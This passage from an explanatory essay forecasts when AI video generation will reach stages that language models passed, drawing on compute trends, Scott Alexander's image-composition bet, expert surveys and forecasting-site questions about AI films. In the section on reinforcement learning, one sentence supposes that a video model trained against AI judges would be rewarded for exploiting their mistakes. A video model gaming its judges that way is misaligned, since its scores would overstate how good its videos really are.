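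Larger models also cost more to run. Interconnects argued in 2024 that there is little to gain from scaling up a video model that already takes ten minutes to make a clip. Coignion and colleagues estimate that generating videos accounts for about two thirds of the electricity that text-to-video services use in 2026, and training for most of the rest. Developers could avoid some of this cost by training a smaller model on more data. Chickering and colleagues found that training on twice the optimal amount of data per weight raises an image generator's loss by less than 0.5%, but raises a language model's loss considerably more. But this approach requires enough good video, and developers have to discard much of what they collect.

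Room for growth is only useful if companies use it, and OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's computing capacity to other products. Coignion and colleagues count two major video products that closed in 2026. Their main scenario assumes that the energy for each training run grows by 15% a year, or about 1.75 times by 2030. Epoch AI finds that spending on the largest AI training runs has grown 2.4 times a year, which would be 33 times over the same four years. If both trends held, video models would fall further behind in compute and their room for growth would increase. A large gap can therefore mean that companies see better uses for their chips, and it doesn't show when video will catch up.

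Video could also gain compute without a large budget of its own. If a company trains one network on text, images and video, as Google does with Gemini Omni, the video generator benefits from compute that the company would have used for language anyway. Such a model's total training compute may be far above Seaweed-7B's, but we can't tell from that total how much the company has invested in video.

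## Forecasting image and video progress from the history of language models

To forecast from the stage video has reached, a forecaster has to assume how fast it will move through the later ones. The forecaster can add video's lag to the known dates of the later language-model stages, which assumes the same speed, or lengthen or shorten the intervals between those dates to assume a different one.

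### When will video reach the stage of o1?

The simplest forecast assumes that video models trail language models by a fixed lag. GPT-3 showed in-context learning in May 2020, and Hochlehnert and colleagues demonstrated it in video models in November 2026, six and a half years later. OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason in writing before answering, in September 2024. If the lag stays the same, video models will reach o1's stage in March 2031.

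OpenAI's comparison of Sora 2 with GPT-3.5 implies a much earlier date. Sora 2 came out two years and ten months after ChatGPT, and adding that lag to o1's release date gives July 2027.

A fixed lag assumes that video takes as long as language did to get from one stage to the next. OpenAI's placements suggest that video is faster. If the first Sora matches GPT-1 and Sora 2 matches ChatGPT, video made the same progress in 19 months that language models made in 53, which is 2.8 times as fast. Language models needed another 22 months to get from ChatGPT to o1. At video's faster pace, the same step would take about eight months, so video would have reached o1's stage in May 2026.

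Other matches give other dates:

| Milestones matched | Assumption | Video reaches o1's stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sora with GPT-1, Sora 2 with ChatGPT | 2.8 times the pace of language | May 2026 |
| Sora 2 with ChatGPT | Fixed lag of 2 years 10 months | July 2027 |
| Veo 3's zero-shot results with GPT-2, in-context learning with GPT-3 | 1.07 times the pace of language | Late 2030 |
| In-context learning with GPT-3 | Fixed lag of 6 years 6 months | March 2031 |
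| Sora with GPT-1, in-context learning with GPT-3 | 0.7 times the pace of language | Early 2033 |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from the choice of milestones. With a fixed lag, matching Sora 2 to ChatGPT instead of in-context learning to GPT-3 moves the forecast by three years and eight months. Replacing the fixed lag with OpenAI's faster pace moves it by another fourteen months.

Forecasts based on pace also depend heavily on which language model an image or video model is compared with. If OpenAI had compared Sora 2 with GPT-3 instead of GPT-3.5, the same method would give April 2029 instead of May 2026.

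Only the May 2026 date has passed. By coincidence, researchers reported that month that they had trained a video model on puzzles with reinforcement learning, the method used to train o1. If using that method is enough to reach the stage, the May forecast was right and all the later dates are already wrong. But the video model's gains were far smaller than o1's in mathematics. The size of the gain is the better test, because o1 became a milestone for its large improvement, and the May forecast failed that test.

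The late 2030 date has the most consistent basis because it uses one definition of the stages throughout. Video reached zero-shot use six years and seven months after language, and in-context learning six years and six months after. However, three researchers worked on both video papers, so the time between them may partly reflect when the team ran its experiments. The lag was also much shorter for reinforcement learning, which reached video 20 months after o1.

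### Will the lag shrink or grow?

Video researchers could adopt reinforcement learning quickly because it had already worked for o1. Language researchers took 32 months to get from chain-of-thought prompts to o1. Copying a known method saves the time that others spent on ideas that failed. But the method still needs a base model good enough to benefit from it, which may be why the early gains in video were small.

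Joint training could shorten the lag further. If one network handles both text and video, as in Gemini Omni, advances in reasoning may improve both at once. The history of language models would then be a poor basis for a forecast, because video would no longer pass through the stages separately. The timing of progress would depend on when the developer released its next model and how much of the reasoning carried over to images and video.

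Developers could also train video models with hundreds of times more compute before matching the amount used for the largest language models. They may also find ways to make long videos with less compute. In Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*, Tianwei Yin, a research scientist at the image-editing start-up Reve, describes generating a video frame by frame, so that each step handles only a small part of it. Yin expected systems to generate five-minute videos by the following year and hour-long ones not long after. As of late 2026, Seedance 2.5 generates 30 seconds of video in a single pass.

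Competition was intense for a time. Activant Capital quotes the founder of Fal, which hosts video models, as saying that the top five models had a half-life of roughly 30 days through mid-2025. At that rate, about half of the list would change every month.

Limits on training data could slow progress in video generation. Language models learned from the enormous amount of text already online, but well-captioned video is scarce, developers discard much of the video they collect, and legal disputes over its use are growing.

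Reinforcement learning also needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or the path through a maze, but not whether a dancer moves naturally. AI judges can score videos of dancers, but they accept many failures, and training would reward a video model for exploiting the judges' mistakes.

Practice is also more expensive in video than in text. At the prices Zeller and colleagues gave for their visual puzzles, a million attempts would cost $3.2 million in video and about $50 in text. A developer pays less than the retail price, but video would still cost much more.

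Companies may not think the expense worthwhile, as OpenAI's closure of Sora suggests. FutureSearch (2026), a company that makes forecasts with AI, argues that the market favours tools for film-makers over systems that make a whole film from a prompt. It also notes that Google has put about $75 million into a partnership with the film company A24, so investment has not stopped.

A new method can spread to video within months once someone has shown that it works in language. Reliable results and mass use depend more on data, computing costs and customers, so they could take much longer. A single lag is unlikely to predict both the spread of methods and these later stages.

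### The bet on image composition

Forecasters who have given dates have usually described a task and predicted when AI would be able to do it. The best-documented case for images began in June 2022, when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was trying to make stained-glass pictures with DALL·E 2. The model drew most of the things in a prompt but combined them wrongly. For example, when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut.

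This is a failure of compositionality, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* as understanding how sentences are put together out of their parts. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most such problems, and expected them to disappear after a few months of research. A reader called Vitor replied that the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence, and the two bet $100 on it.

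Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would make ten pictures for each of five prompts, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert. Alexander would win if, for three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

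| Date | Best model tested | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Alexander claimed to have won the bet after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, so if he was right, a model could already pass when the two men made the bet. Imagen did not generate people, so Alexander used robots. Readers objected that several details were wrong, and Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had its staff judge the same pictures. They accepted only the picture of a cat in a top hat, objecting that the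 bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and that the red basketball was too orange. Alexander withdrew the claim.

Other forecasters also expected an early win. Metaculus, a website that scores people's predictions, asked in *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) whether a model would satisfy Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, in 2023. Its forecasters put the chance at 90%, but no model satisfied him that year. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen still correctly expected Alexander to win by 2025.

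GPT-4o passed all five prompts in June 2025, each on its first attempt. Alexander had won, but the improvement had taken far longer than a few months. By his own marking, however, a model had passed in September 2022, 33 months before the official result. That gap is almost as long as the lag between ChatGPT and Sora 2.

The terms were generous. A model that drew each prompt correctly only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one good picture in ten attempts, and a 77% chance of passing three or more of the five prompts. Vitor later agreed, in a comment on Marcus's newsletter, that counting only the best picture made the task too easy. This did not affect the result, because GPT-4o didn't need the extra attempts.

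In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won but denies that the result shows mastery of compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and companies can fix particular failures without solving the general problem. GPT-4o failed four times in a row when Marcus asked it for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels.

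But memorised prompts can't explain all of the progress. A reader of Astral Codex Ten gave ChatGPT altered versions of two examples that Marcus had used in 2022, and it drew both well. It made many errors in a more detailed picture of a woman writing with her left hand, with her watch showing 3:20. GPT-4o also failed a harder prompt that Alexander had written, about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. Image models had become much better at combining a few elements but still made errors when a prompt included more of them.

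Alexander thinks image models will overcome this when they can draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue. Marcus predicted that failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. With a year to go, the evidence favours Marcus. In GenEval 2's human evaluation of models from 2025 and earlier, even the best model got most of the prompts wrong.

### What the experts expected

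AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when AI would manage specific tasks. The median answers below, from the first two surveys, are the years by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of managing each task. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares these forecasts with what had happened by 2023.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Achieved, according to Alexander |
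|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good history essay for high school | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a best-selling novel | 2046 | 2032 | Not yet |
| Group images of unfamiliar kinds of object | Mid-2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture of it | 2024 | 2027 | Not yet |
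| Turn a clip of a scene into a realistic video from another angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 or not yet |

The experts expected AI to manage the video task after the essay, three years later in the first survey and two years later in the second. Alexander's article lists the video task as achieved in 2021 in one table but as not yet achieved in the others. If 2021 is right, AI managed the video task before the essay, contrary to the experts' forecasts.

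Survey respondents were generally poor at predicting the order in which AI would manage tasks. In the 2022 survey, the correlation between how soon they expected AI to manage tasks and how soon it did was only 0.1 to 0.2. This is a problem for forecasting by stages, which relies on knowing what comes next.

The 2016 dates look better than the 2022 ones. Six milestones arrived earlier than the 2016 dates and six later, while nine arrived ahead of the 2022 dates and none after them. Three months after the 2022 survey, ChatGPT met five milestones that the experts had placed four to ten years away. The experts had also given future dates for tasks that AI had already done, including the Python one.

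Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable and give much the same number whenever they're asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. A forecaster who adds a fixed lag to the history of language models at least avoids this habit, because the starting date doesn't move.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey in a series, which polled 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. For the 32 tasks also included in the previous survey, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later.

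The wording of a question can matter more than any of these changes. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability of this happening by particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. This is much harder to forecast than the stage of video, but the 17-year difference is over twice the longest lag between video and language in the forecasts for o1.

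The survey covered essays, novels and hit songs, but none of its 39 tasks was to make a picture or film from a description. The closest task, generating a video of a scene from another angle, starts with real footage. The surveys therefore give no direct expert estimate of how far image or video generation lags behind text.

They also cover only when a task will be feasible, which Grace and colleagues define as when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. By that definition, OpenAI's decision to close Sora would not delay any milestone. A forecast of when people will be able to use a video model has to account for such decisions.

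### Questions about generated films

Forecasting websites have posted questions about AI-generated films, with very different standards for what counts. An early question required only 20 minutes of mostly generated video. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on whether Netflix, Hulu, Disney+ or a similar service would release an AI-generated film or episode before September 2023 ended with a forecast of 1%, and none did. The forecast was good but easy to make, because commercial video models were still very new.

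In early 2023, Alexander opened a harder question on Manifold, a site where people bet mainly with play money. The question is whether, by early 2028, an AI can turn a written request into something comparable to a big-budget studio film, such as a two-hour crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), OpenAI's presentation of Sora raised the estimated probability from about 30% to about 40%. It was 38% in May 2025 and 26% in April 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced Sora's closure. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* shows it back up to 32% in June.

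One trader saw the closure as strong evidence against a film by 2028, because a leading company had decided that video was not worth the compute. Another replied that OpenAI had closed a costly app without giving up its research. The estimate has stayed close to its level before Sora, even though clips have since become longer and gained sound.

Lowering the standard raises the forecast probability considerably. Under a companion question on Manifold, a film as bad as *The Room*, a famously inept drama, would count if its plot made minimal sense. In September 2024, traders gave this a 68% chance.

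FutureSearch thinks a studio-quality AI film is very unlikely by January 2028. People have made long films with AI, including the 95-minute *Hell Grind* and the 75-minute *Dreams of Violets*, but these films needed thousands of separate generations and heavy editing. Reviewers still complained of nonsensical plots and awkward dialogue.

A two-hour film made of 30-second clips needs 240 of them. If each clip had a 99% chance of being good enough, all 240 would be good enough only 9% of the time (0.99²⁴⁰). A language model could improve those odds by planning the shots, checking the clips and replacing the bad ones, which FutureSearch considers the most plausible route to success. One Manifold trader thinks any combination of models should count, as long as the user only writes a short prompt. The answer in 2028 may therefore depend as much on language models as on video generators.

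A 2022 Metaculus question is about when a film made entirely by AI will top the charts of a major streaming service. In October 2025, the median forecast was June 2029, with half of the probability between January 2027 and July 2038. For another Metaculus question, *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023), the median forecast in March 2025 was July 2030.

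These forecasts put a hit film about three years before the date the 2022 expert survey gave for a best-selling novel. Differences between the forecasters are a likelier explanation for this gap than video moving ahead of text. The two sets of forecasts came from different people, three years apart, and the 2022 experts had not yet seen ChatGPT.
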